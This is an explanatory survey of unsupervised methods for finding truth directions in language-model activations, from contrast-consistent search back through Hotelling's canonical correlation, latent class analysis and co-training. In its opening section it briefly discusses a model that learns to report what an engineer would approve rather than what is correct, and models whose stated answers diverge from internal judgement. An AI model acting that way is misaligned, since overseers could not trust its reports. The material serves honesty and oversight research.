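# Multi-view redundancy and the unsupervised search for truth in language models

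## Views, probes and the search for truth without labels

Multi-view redundancy is the assumption in machine learning that, when data come in two or more descriptions, each description alone carries nearly all the information that they carry together about some quantity of interest. Where this holds, a program can learn from the agreement between the descriptions, with few labelled examples or none. Since 2022, researchers have applied the idea to language models. They give a model two versions of one question and search its internal activations for a feature on which the versions agree, hoping that this feature is the model's representation of what is true.

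### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates at each of a series of layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers. When this model processes "The city of Paris is in France.", each layer produces one list for the final full stop. Researchers usually study that token's list because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole sentence.

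One can treat the list as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is another list, *w*, with one weight per activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a single number, which measures how far along the direction the sentence lies. A linear probe turns this number into a probability:

p(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*))

Here *h* is the sentence's activations, *μ* is the average activations over the training sentences, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Ordinary training uses many sentences labeled true or false and adjusts *w* until the probabilities fit the labels. If the probe then gives high probabilities to new true sentences and low ones to new false sentences, researchers call *w* a truth direction.

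Probing was in use before it was applied to truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the technique to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of image-recognition networks. A probe shows only that some weighted sum of the activations sorts the examples correctly. It does not show why the sum works, and most of the problems in this field come from that gap.

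### Why avoid labels

Labels come from people, who can only label what they know. This is a serious limit for hard questions, such as whether a long program contains a subtle bug. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) gave two motives for their work in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to write answers people rate highly may produce errors the raters cannot detect. They expected that larger models alone would not fix this, because the fault lies in the training objective rather than the models' abilities.

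In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) compared people with a language model at guessing which of two blog posts was written by a man, when the other was written by a woman. Five people were right about 60% of the time. The model reached 80% using labels it had generated itself, as accurate as when it used the correct labels. The researchers could measure accuracy because the bloggers had stated their gender, but correct labels don't exist in the cases that motivate the research.

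Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that better raters would not fully solve the problem. They consider a model that learns to judge whether code is correct while an engineer marks its answers. If every mark during training is right, the model can earn a perfect score either by reporting whether the code is correct or by reporting what the engineer would conclude. The two policies differ only on code whose bugs the engineer would miss. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method is indifferent between systems that perform equally well in training, it may produce the one that imitates the engineer, even with perfect feedback. The result depends on that indifference, so it would not apply to a method that looked inside the system and favoured one policy over the other. But a probe trained on the engineer's marks would not obviously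 be such a method, since those marks fit "correct" and "the engineer would approve" equally well.

A model can judge a claim correctly and still answer wrongly, so asking it is not always enough. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models judge proposed answers under awkward instructions, such as using "No" to mean "correct" or answering a negated question. They scored the results by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random true item above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. Under these instructions, the AUROC of the models' stated verdicts fell by 0.127 on average. It fell by only 0.024 for a linear reading of the activations from which they had removed the directions that shift with the instructions. This shows that useful information about correctness can survive inside a model whose answers have become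 unreliable, though it doesn't demonstrate a label-free search, because they used labels to fit the original reading.

The target of the search is therefore the model's own judgement, which may not match the facts. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the most probable answer in the system's own judgement. Researchers nearly always score their methods against benchmark answers, so they measure truthfulness. Honest answers are truthful only where the model is right, which is one reason experimenters favour easy statements.

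Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, point out that where nobody can supply the right answers, nobody can check a label-free method either, so it may fail without anyone noticing. The case for such a method has to rest on tests in easier settings and on some reason to expect it to work the same way in harder ones.

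### Views, latents and contrast pairs

A view is one of two or more descriptions of the same item. For a web page, one view is the text on the page and another is the text of the links that point to it. Views are redundant about a target when either one alone is nearly enough to determine it. For example, the text on a page usually shows whether it is the home page of a university course, and the text of the links often does too. A latent is an unobserved variable that shapes the data. In an example from Friedl and colleagues, sunshine is a latent for someone who has only measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Similarly, the truth of each sentence is a latent for a program that is given sentences without labels.

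Conditional independence is a stricter condition than redundancy. Once the target is known, one view must give no further information about the other. If we already know that a page belongs to a course, finding "homework" on it should not make any particular link text more or less likely. Real data often break this rule. The word "physics" will appear both on the page of a physics course and in the links to it, so the two views share the subject as well as the fact that this is a course page. A program that searches for whatever the views have in common might return the subject instead.

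With language models, the views usually come from a contrast pair, which is the same question completed with opposite answers. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, give the example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes each text separately and produces a list of activations for each. Exactly one of the two texts is true, so a feature that tracks truth must be high on one and low on the other. The two views agree in the sense that both values imply the same answer to the question. Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction with this property.

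The plainest difference between the two texts is their last word, which has nothing to do with truth. Burns and colleagues remove much of its effect by averaging the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtracting that average from each of them, then doing the same for the "No" texts:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here φ stands for the activations, x⁺ and x⁻ for the "Yes" and "No" texts, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ for the two averages. Subtracting the averages removes any effect of "Yes" that is the same in every text, but not effects that vary from question to question.

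Contrast pairs are highly redundant and far from conditionally independent. The two texts match word for word up to the answer, so their activations also share the topic, the tone and any opinion mentioned in the question. Requiring opposite readings for the two texts rules out some of these shared features, such as the topic, which is the same in both. But if the question mentions that Alice thinks cats are mammals, one text matches her opinion and the other doesn't, so agreement with Alice flips between the texts just as truth does.

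### Contained, picked out, oriented

An unsupervised search for truth raises three separate questions that are easy to confuse: whether the views contain the intended feature, whether the method picks it out from the other features they share, and which end of the resulting direction corresponds to "true".

Researchers can test containment wherever they have labels by training a supervised probe. If the probe fails, there is no linear feature for a label-free search to find. Burns and colleagues' version of the assumption requires that the model can evaluate the statement and that it actually does so while processing the text. There is good evidence that this holds for simple facts. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that reads layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and classifies 94% of clear-cut statements correctly.

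Wording alone does not explain such results. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, then tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), published probes for models with 13 and 70 billion parameters reach 97% accuracy on this transfer, while a classifier that uses only the wording reaches 49%.

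The evidence for truth directions is weaker for harder statements. Poulis and colleagues found near-perfect probes for single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, starting in the early to middle layers. They found a readable direction only in later layers for arithmetic and for counting how many of five cities lie in a given country. They conclude that truth directions break down when a judgement depends on intermediate results.

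Negated statements also exposed probes that were tracking something other than truth. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain statements got almost everything backwards on statements containing "not", with an AUROC near 0. A probe that tracked whether words belong together would do this, because "Paris" and "France" belong together whether or not the sentence denies the link. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability a 70-billion-parameter model assigns to its text was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. Testing on negated statements can expose a probe that tracks word association, but it doesn't separate "true" from "commonly believed". Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't do so either.

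A label-free method can miss a feature that is present in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews, built contrast pairs that labelled each review positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. In a plot of the activations, the reviews still grouped by sentiment, but less prominently than by the random word. On these prompts the label-free methods scored 50% on sentiment, which is chance, and often sorted the reviews almost perfectly by the random word. Salience determined which feature the methods found. A feature is salient if it stands out in the activations, for example because much of their variation lies along its direction. A few dozen labels would have ruled out the random word, but a method without labels needs some other way to pick out sentiment.

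The remaining problem is the probe's orientation. Suppose a probe along *w* gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the "No" text 0.1. Reversing the sign of every weight, and of any constant term, changes the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9. They still add up to one and are just as confident, so a test based only on consistency and confidence must give *w* and −*w* the same score. This sign ambiguity is a single missing bit of information, and researchers usually use labels to supply it when they report accuracy. Burns and colleagues score both signs on the test set and report the better result, while Canavan and colleagues choose the sign with the higher AUROC.

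The practice slightly inflates a method's measured accuracy, which can never fall below 50%. On a test set of 400 questions, the size that Burns and colleagues used for most of their datasets, random guessing would score about 52% on average. The problem is more serious if researchers choose the sign separately for each dataset. The early-layer probe of Poulis and colleagues, which is right on plain statements and backwards on negated ones, would then appear highly accurate on both.

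Burns and colleagues describe a way to fix the probe's sign without labels, in principle. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The side where the probe puts the joined statement is therefore the "false" side. This method works only if the model evaluates conjunctions properly. It would also orient a probe for common belief just as well, because people do not believe a conjunction when they reject half of it.

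Orientation thus takes one bit to settle, and researchers can at least measure containment on questions whose answers they know. Picking out the feature is harder, because the method must work on questions nobody can answer. The problem is to find what conditions the views and the model must meet for agreement between views to pick out truth rather than some other feature they share. Statisticians were studying a more general form of this problem, how to find what two sets of measurements have in common, as early as 1936.

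## Canonical correlation and latent classes: what two or three views determine (from 1936)

*Relations Between Two Sets of Variates* (Hotelling, 1936) opens with the example of two marksmen who stand side by side and fire at the same moment. Each misses partly through his own error and partly because the same wind pushes both shots. Each shot has a horizontal and a vertical deviation, so each marksman supplies a set of measurements. The two sets are two views, and the wind is a latent variable.

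### Hotelling's method

Hotelling's method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), looks for one weighted sum of the measurements in each view such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the two views, each with its average subtracted, and let *a* and *b* be the weights. CCA solves this problem:

maximise *a*ᵀΣ₁₂*b*, subject to *a*ᵀΣ₁₁*a* = 1 and *b*ᵀΣ₂₂*b* = 1

Σ₁₁ and Σ₂₂ contain the variances and covariances within each view, and Σ₁₂ contains the covariances between the views. The two constraints give both sums a variance of 1, so the quantity to maximise is their correlation.

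Setting the derivatives to zero gives Σ₁₂*b* = ρΣ₁₁*a* and Σ₂₁*a* = ρΣ₂₂*b*, where ρ is the correlation and Σ₂₁ is Σ₁₂ transposed. Solving the second equation for *b* and substituting it into the first gives

Σ₁₁⁻¹Σ₁₂Σ₂₂⁻¹Σ₂₁ *a* = ρ² *a*

This is an eigenvalue problem. A solution is a set of weights that the matrix on the left only rescales, and the scaling factor is the squared correlation. There are usually several solutions, and CCA sorts them by ρ. The first pair of sums has the highest correlation of any pair, the second has the highest among pairs uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Hotelling showed that the number of nonzero correlations equals the number of independent components that the two sets share. He also noted that reversing the signs of both sums leaves their correlation unchanged. The same ambiguity leaves open which end of a truth probe's scale means "true".

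Hotelling tried the method on the test scores of 140 seventh-grade children. One view was their speed and power in reading, and the other was their speed and power in arithmetic, where "power" means roughly how hard the material can be before a child fails. The canonical correlations were 0.39 and 0.07. The second was smaller than its standard error, so Hotelling concluded that the data gave evidence of only one mental factor common to reading and arithmetic.

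The weights suggest what that factor was. Up to a common sign, the reading sum was 2.78 times speed minus 2.27 times power, and the arithmetic sum was 2.44 times speed minus power. Children scored high on both sums if they were fast relative to their power, so the factor looks more like speed than general ability. Someone who named it "ability" because they expected the tests to share that would probably have been wrong.

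### A rival that the views share more strongly

Suppose each view consists of two measurements. One is a truth latent plus noise of variance 1, and the other is a rival latent plus noise of variance 0.25. Both latents have variance 1, and all the latents and noises are independent. The two truth measurements then have variance 2 each and covariance 1, because the latent is all they share, so their correlation is 0.5. The two rival measurements have variance 1.25 each and covariance 1, so their correlation is 1/1.25 = 0.8. In the eigenvalue problem, Σ₁₁ and Σ₂₂ are both diagonal with entries 2 and 1.25, Σ₁₂ is the identity matrix, and the eigenvalues are 0.25 and 0.64, the squares of those correlations.

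CCA therefore returns the rival first and truth second. Mixing the two does not help truth. If we scale every measurement to variance 1 and put weight cos θ on truth and sin θ on the rival in both views, the correlation between the sums is

0.5 cos²θ + 0.8 sin²θ

This rises steadily from 0.5 for pure truth to 0.8 for the pure rival. Collecting more data would only make the ranking more certain. Truth is still the second solution, but the correlations give no reason to choose it over the first. A few labels would be enough to choose between them, and the later guarantees for regression after CCA rely on labels in this way.

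If the noise on truth is also reduced to 0.25, both correlations are 0.8, and the formula gives 0.8 cos²θ + 0.8 sin²θ = 0.8 for every θ. A direction halfway between truth and the rival is then as correlated across the views as truth is, and so is any other combination of the two. Hotelling also noted that when *m* correlations coincide, there are *m* independent solutions but no unique way to choose them.

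When the underlying correlations are equal, the sample correlations will almost always differ, so a program will still report one best direction, but the choice is due to chance. Sampling error can also reverse the order of correlations that are nearly equal. Hotelling's standard error for a canonical correlation is approximately (1 − ρ²)/√n, which is 0.018 for a correlation of 0.80 estimated from 400 pairs. A sample of that size could easily rank a direction with an underlying correlation of 0.79 ahead of one with 0.80.

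CCA does avoid one form of salience. If we multiplied the truth measurement by 100 in both views, its correlation would stay at 0.5, because Hotelling designed the method to ignore such changes of scale. A feature comes first because the views share it with little noise, not because it takes up most of the variance. I see no general reason why truth should be the least noisy thing two texts share.

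### What two views leave open

Bach and Jordan (2005), in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Canonical Correlation Analysis*, showed that CCA also follows from a model of how the data arose. A list of hidden variables *z*, independent and normally distributed with variance 1, feeds into both views:

*x*₁ = *W*₁*z* + *μ*₁ + noise₁ and *x*₂ = *W*₂*z* + *μ*₂ + noise₂

The noise may have any structure within a view but must be independent between views. The two views are therefore conditionally independent given *z*. Bach and Jordan proved that the parameter values that make the data most probable have the form

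*W*₁ = Σ₁₁*U*₁*M*₁ and *W*₂ = Σ₂₂*U*₂*M*₂, with *M*₁*M*₂ᵀ = *P*

*U*₁ and *U*₂ contain the canonical weights, and *P* is a diagonal matrix of the canonical correlations. Apart from a limit on their size, *M*₁ and *M*₂ can be any matrices with the right product.

With one hidden variable, *M*₁ and *M*₂ are single numbers. Each is the correlation between the hidden variable and that view's weighted sum, and the data determine only their product, the canonical correlation. If that is 0.8, both could be about 0.89, or one could be 0.96 and the other 0.83. So two views aren't enough to determine which one is more reliable.

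With two hidden variables, the data also leave a rotation undetermined. Instead of truth *t* and rival *r*, we could take (*t* + *r*)/√2 and (*t* − *r*)/√2 as the hidden variables. They are also independent with variance 1, and after a matching change to *W*₁ and *W*₂ they fit the data exactly as well. This is true even when the canonical correlations differ, as with 0.5 and 0.8. CCA still returns separate directions in that case because it sorts by correlation, but the fit is no evidence that those directions are the real causes. Bach and Jordan's result identifies the subspace that the shared variables span in each view, which excludes anything private to one view but doesn't determine which directions within the subspace correspond to *t* and *r*.

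Allowing nonlinear functions of the views does not remove the problem. Hirschfeld and Gebelein introduced the maximal correlation, and Rényi later studied it. *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality* (Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues, 2013) defines it as the largest value of E[*f*(*X*)*g*(*Y*)] over all functions *f* and *g* with mean 0 and variance 1. It is zero only if *X* and *Y* are independent. *On the maximal correlation of some stochastic processes* (2024) shows that if two views are independent given a third variable, their maximal correlation is at most the product of their maximal correlations with that variable. So if truth were the only link between two views, a maximal correlation of 0.8 between them would guarantee at least 0.8 between each view and truth. But the same bound holds for a rival that is the only link. If truth and a rival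 both link the views and are independent of each other, the overall maximal correlation equals that of whichever the views share more strongly, by a theorem of Witsenhausen's that Anantharam and colleagues reproduce. If the variables in the worked example are normally distributed, nonlinear functions can't raise the figure of 0.8, because the identity function is already optimal for a normal pair, as the survey *Communication for Generating Correlation* (2019) notes.

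### Three votes and no answer key

A third view can determine how reliable each view is. Dawid and Skene (1979) studied this problem for medical records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Observers make mistakes when they record facts about a patient, and often nobody has the true response to check them against. Dawid and Skene treated the true response as a latent class and used the EM algorithm to estimate each observer's error rates. The algorithm uses the current error rates to compute the probability of each class for each patient, then uses those probabilities to update the error rates, and repeats until the estimates converge.

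In a simple case one can do without the repetition. Let *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ be three votes on each item, coded +1 or −1, and let *Y* be the item's class, coded the same way. Assume that the votes are independent given the class, and that errors are symmetric, so vote *i* is right with the same probability *pᵢ* in both classes. Define

*aᵢ* = E[*vᵢY*] = 2*pᵢ* − 1

This is 1 for a perfect vote and 0 for a guess. The product *vᵢY* is +1 when vote *i* is right and −1 when it is wrong, and under these assumptions one vote's being right is independent of another's. Since *Y*² = 1,

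E₁₂ = E[*v*₁*v*₂] = E[(*v*₁*Y*)(*v*₂*Y*)] = *a*₁*a*₂

The left-hand side needs no labels, because it depends only on how often the two votes agree. With two votes there is one equation for two unknowns, as in Bach and Jordan's model. A third vote adds E₁₃ = *a*₁*a*₃ and E₂₃ = *a*₂*a*₃. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves *a*₁², so

*a*₁ = √(E₁₂E₁₃/E₂₃)

Suppose votes 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, votes 1 and 3 on 70%, and votes 2 and 3 on 65%. Then E₁₂ = 0.48, E₁₃ = 0.40 and E₂₃ = 0.30, so *a*₁ = √(0.48 × 0.40/0.30) = √0.64 = 0.8. Dividing gives *a*₂ = 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and *a*₃ = 0.40/0.8 = 0.5. The accuracies, (1 + *aᵢ*)/2, are 90%, 80% and 75%.

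Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, used this calculation to combine cheap, unreliable sources of labels, such as a short program that searches television captions for a politician's name. On simpler tasks, their method learned the sources' accuracies 170 times faster on average than earlier methods. The equations also hold with all three signs reversed, which would make the accuracies 10%, 20% and 25%, so Fu and colleagues assume that the sources are better than random on average.

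A larger problem is that the derivation never uses the fact that *Y* is the truth. Suppose the votes instead match common belief 90%, 80% and 75% of the time, with independent errors. The agreement rates are then the same, so the formula gives the same results. If common belief is right about 70% of the statements, and the votes' errors in matching it don't depend on whether it is right, each *aᵢ* is only 0.4 times as large when measured against the truth.

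| Vote | *aᵢ* from the formula | Accuracy if the shared latent is truth | Accuracy about truth if the shared latent is common belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 90% | 66% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 80% | 62% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 75% | 60% |

The three votes alone cannot distinguish the last two columns. The formula measures how closely each vote follows whatever all three share, but identifying what they share requires other information.

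The formula can also go wrong when only two votes share a rival. Suppose all three votes are 80% accurate, but the first two make some of the same mistakes, so E₁₂ is 0.64 instead of 0.36. The formula then estimates 90% accuracy for each of them and 72.5% for the third, so the vote with independent errors ranks last.

### Checking the assumption

Pepe and Janes (2005) point out in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* that three yes-or-no tests give no way to check whether the votes are independent given the class. If error rates may differ between classes, there are seven unknowns: the proportion of positive cases and two error rates per test. Three tests have eight possible combinations of results, whose frequencies must add up to one, so the data provide only seven free numbers, and estimating the unknowns uses all of them.

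A fourth vote provides a check. In the symmetric case, E₁₂E₃₄, E₁₃E₂₄ and E₁₄E₂₃ should all equal *a*₁*a*₂*a*₃*a*₄. Hotelling discussed the same kind of condition, called vanishing tetrads, in 1936 because the psychologist Charles Spearman's theory of a single factor behind all mental tests required it. Votes that all track common belief would also pass, so the check gives evidence about whether the votes share a single latent variable, but not about what that variable is. If the check fails, the remedy is also uncertain. Pepe and Janes cite work by Albert and Dodd, who found that different forms of dependence usually can't be distinguished.

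Pepe and Janes applied latent class analysis to three hearing tests on 666 subjects, for whom they also had a reliable measure of impairment. The analysis estimated that 54% of the subjects were impaired, when the true rate was 42%. It also made the tests look far more accurate than they were. Spencer (2008), who reviews these data in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, reports that the first test's estimated false-positive rate was 13%, when the actual rate was 40%. The classification rule from the analysis, which counted a subject as impaired if at least two tests were positive, wrongly flagged 42% of the unimpaired and missed 30% of the impaired. The independence assumption was false because the tests' errors were strongly related within each true class, but no one could have detected this from the three tests alone.

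Spencer also describes a survey by Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau that more closely resembles the search for truth in language models. They asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a poor or failing grade, then checked the university's records. The latent class analysis estimated that the first question missed 2% of those who had such a grade, but the records showed that it missed 26%. Presumably many people who had forgotten or concealed a bad grade did so every time they were asked, so their three answers agreed with one another but not with the records. Asking a language model one question in several wordings could fail in the same way.

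Spencer takes a general explanation of this bias from earlier work by Uebersax. Error rates measured against the latent class cannot exceed the true error rates if the tests detect the latent class better than chance and if, once the latent class is known, the true class gives no further information about the test results. The common-belief example meets both conditions, which is why its accuracies are inflated.

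Sometimes there is more than one candidate for the true class. A defendant may be guilty although the evidence is too weak to prove it, and Spencer observes that the correct verdict then depends on whether "correct" refers to the facts or to the proof. Judges and juries hear the same evidence, so their agreement seems better suited to measuring correctness in the sense of proof. In medicine, Dendukuri, Hadgu and Wang build the distinction into the model in *Modeling Conditional Dependence Between Diagnostic Tests Due To Multiple Latent Variables*, where tests based on different biological phenomena measure different latent variables, each an imperfect sign of the disease. Using such a model requires knowing which test measures what. Janes and Pepe (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, likewise conclude that the justification for latent class analysis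 must rest partly on a clear clinical definition of the disease and on knowledge of how the tests work.

### Estimating a model's errors without labels

Steinhardt and Liang (2016) extended the three-view argument to machine learning in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*. They wanted to estimate how badly a trained classifier performs on new, unlabelled data that may be quite different from its training data. They assume that each input splits into three parts that are independent given the class, and that the classifier's loss, its numerical penalty for errors, is a sum with one class-dependent term per part. For each part *v*, they want to find a matrix *M*ᵥ of the average scores that the classifier gives to class *i* when the true class is *j*. These matrices and the class frequencies π together determine the expected loss.

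Labels would give the matrices directly. Without labels, Steinhardt and Liang use averages of products of the scores, as the vote formula does. If *h*ᵥ is the list of scores from part *v*, independence gives

E[*h*₁*h*₂ᵀ] = *M*₁ diag(π) *M*₂ᵀ

Similar equations hold for the other pairs and for the product of all three. Solving them together recovers the matrices and the class frequencies, whatever the shape of the data's distribution. Steinhardt and Liang note that exact recovery is impossible with only two parts.

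Even three views don't determine which name belongs to which class. If the people who produced the new data had swapped the names of the digits 0 and 1, no amount of unlabelled data would show it. The method therefore reports the lowest loss over all ways of naming the classes, which is the true loss only if the classifier already matches the right names on average.

Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits. To guarantee three independent views, they built each image from three different pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They then changed the brightness across the test images by increasing amounts, and the estimated loss stayed close to the real one. This confirms that the algebra works when the assumption holds, but it is not evidence that ordinary images satisfy the assumption, because the parts of a single handwritten 4 share a style of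 writing. Steinhardt and Liang allow for this by requiring independence only given a finer class, such as one particular way of writing a 4, but someone must still know which finer classes count as a 4. They call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework.

To train a classifier as well as evaluate one, they add a "seed model", an initial classifier good enough to match the classes to their names. In one experiment they trained it on 300 labelled digits and used unlabelled images to adapt it to the altered digits. The adapted classifier generally did well, but its results varied more than when the seed was trained on 10,000 labels.

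## Co-training: learning from two views and a few labels (1998–2010)

Steinhardt and Liang needed three views to estimate a classifier's errors, and an initial classifier to match the classes to their names. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, had trained a classifier using two views and a handful of labels, but they made the strong assumption that either view alone is enough to classify every item. They tested the method by finding course home pages on university websites, using the text on each page and the text of links to it as the two views. Labelling pages by hand is slow, but a program can quickly collect millions of unlabelled ones.

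### The algorithm

Co-training starts from a small set of labelled pages and a random pool of 75 unlabelled ones. It then repeats four steps:

1. Train one classifier on the page text of the labelled pages, and another on the link text of the same pages.
2. From the pool, let each classifier pick the one page that it most confidently classes as a course page and the three that it most confidently classes as something else.
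3. Add these pages to the labelled set, with the labels that the classifiers gave them.
4. Refill the pool with eight random pages.

The method passes information between the views. Suppose the link classifier has learned that "my advisor" usually points to a professor's page. It can then confidently label such a page even if the page's text is unlike anything in the labelled set, which gives the page classifier an example it could not have labelled itself. If the two views were identical, neither classifier could provide information the other lacked.

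### What agreement rules out

If each view is enough to classify a page, there is a rule for page text and a rule for link text that are both always right, so the two never disagree. Blum and Mitchell call any pair of rules that never disagree compatible with the data. Unlabelled pages can eliminate incompatible pairs, but they can't show which compatible pair is correct.

The two views can be drawn as a graph, with a dot on the left for each page text, a dot on the right for each link text, and a line joining two dots whenever some page has both. Compatible rules must give the same answer at both ends of every line, and therefore throughout any connected group of dots, so a single label determines the answer for the whole group. Blum and Mitchell also use the idea of two views to describe Yarowsky's earlier work on words with several meanings. All uses of "plant" in one document usually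 mean the same thing, either a factory or a living thing, so the document serves as one view and the neighbouring words as the other.

Under the second assumption, conditional independence, any course-page text can occur with any course-page link. All course pages therefore form one connected group in the graph, and all other pages form a second. There are only four ways to label two groups, so only four pairs of rules are compatible: the correct pair, its exact reverse, "always yes" and "always no".

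Blum and Mitchell first call independence somewhat plausible, because different people write a page and the links to it. In a footnote they concede that it is less plausible given its consequence that unlabelled data nearly determine the answer, which rarely happens in practice.

### Why a weak start is enough

Blum and Mitchell's theorem begins with a weakly useful predictor, a rule that labels examples positive reasonably often and whose positive labels are right more often than they would be if assigned at random. For course pages, such a rule might check whether the word "handouts" appears on the page. Under the two assumptions, one weakly useful predictor in the first view and enough unlabelled data are sufficient to learn an accurate classifier, provided that a program can learn the kind of rule used in the second view from randomly mislabelled examples.

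The proof treats the predictor's answers as noisy labels for the other view. Let *p* be the proportion of course pages, *c* the proportion of pages that contain "handouts", and *q* the proportion of those that are course pages. The word then mislabels a fraction α of the course pages and a fraction β of the others:

α = 1 − *qc*/*p* and β = (1 − *q*)*c*/(1 − *p*)

Adding the two gives

α + β = 1 − *c*(*q* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*))

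This is below 1 whenever *q* is greater than *p*. Blum and Mitchell show that a program that can learn from labels with ordinary random noise can also learn in this case, even if one of the two error rates is well above a half.

Suppose 22% of pages are course pages, "handouts" appears on 10% of all pages, and half of those are course pages. Then the word misses 77% of course pages (α = 0.77) and appears on 6% of other pages (β = 0.06). Conditional independence means that it misses course pages at the same rate whatever their link text. Among pages with a link text that occurs only for courses, 23% will get a positive label, and among pages with any other link text, 6% will. With enough pages, a learner can tell these two rates apart and so recover the classes almost perfectly.

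If "handouts" were rarer on course pages than on other pages, the two levels would swap and the learner would produce the reversed classifier. The learner needs the starting rule only to distinguish the target from its opposite.

### The web-page experiment

Blum and Mitchell tried the algorithm on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments. They set aside 263 pages for testing, kept the labels of 12 others (3 course pages and 9 non-course pages), and used the remaining 776 as unlabelled data. Over 30 rounds, the classifiers added up to 240 labels. For comparison, Blum and Mitchell trained the same kinds of classifier on the 12 labelled pages alone. A combined classifier multiplied the probabilities from the two views.

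| Error rate | Page text | Link text | Both combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 labels only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Always answering "no" would be wrong on 22% of the pages. Co-training halved the errors of the page-text and combined classifiers but barely helped the link classifier. Blum and Mitchell suggest that links may contain too few words to determine the class. If so, the link view did not meet the assumption that each view is sufficient on its own. The figures are averages over five random splits of one data set with one target, and they say that further experiments are needed to explain the pattern.

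### A rival that starts ahead

The theorem assumes that the starting rule's errors are random with respect to the second view. Suppose instead that each page makes one true or false claim and uses one of two templates, A or B. Half the claims are true, half the pages use template A, and truth and template are independent. Each view perfectly reveals both features. A starting rule based on page text labels pages "true" or "false". Its labels match the truth on 60% of pages and the template on 70%, counting "true" for A and "false" for B as matches.

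If truth and template influence the rule separately, these figures imply the following rates:

| Claim | Template | Pages that the starting rule labels "true" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | A | 80% |
| True | B | 40% |
| False | A | 60% |
| False | B | 20% |

When trained on these labels, the link classifier fits them best by predicting the more common label in each row. That label is "true" for both rows with template A and "false" for both rows with template B, so the classifier learns the template. Its predictions match 70% of the starting labels, whereas a classifier that followed truth would match 60%. No combination of the two features does better than the template alone.

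The new labels match the template on every page but match truth on only half, no better than chance. The starting labels contained some information about truth, and one round of training removed it. If the page classifier then learns from the link classifier, it will learn the template too. The two will then agree on every page, so further rounds will change nothing. If the starting rule had matched truth on 70% of pages and the template on 60%, the same process would have produced a perfect classifier for truth.

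Each view still suffices in this example, but conditional independence fails because the template in one view reveals the template in the other, even when we know whether the claim is true. The graph has four connected groups instead of two, one for each row of the table, so it has sixteen compatible labellings. These include truth, the template, and the feature "true with A or false with B".

Labels in co-training therefore determine both which of the compatible features is the target and what its sign is. Under conditional independence, they are needed only for the sign, so the theorem gives the impression that labels hardly matter.

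In the template example, a dozen correct labels would usually be enough for both purposes. Truth and the template agree on all twelve randomly chosen pages with probability 1 in 4,096, and the pages include at least one from each of the four groups about 87% of the time. But co-training fits a classifier to the twelve pages and adds its most confident predictions to the labelled set, rather than finding the groups and labelling each one. The template matches truth on nine or more of twelve random pages about 7% of the time, and a classifier trained on such pages could easily start out favouring the template.

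More labels don't help if people can label only pages on which the two features coincide, as with the engineer's marks in Friedl and colleagues' example.

### Measuring error by disagreement

In *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001) showed that the rate at which two classifiers disagree on unlabelled data limits how often they are wrong. They kept Blum and Mitchell's independence assumption but added a way to compute how well co-training has worked, which the earlier theorem lacked.

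If the views are independent given the class, one classifier's output can help predict the other's only through the information it carries about the class. Two classifiers that agree often must therefore be highly informative about the class.

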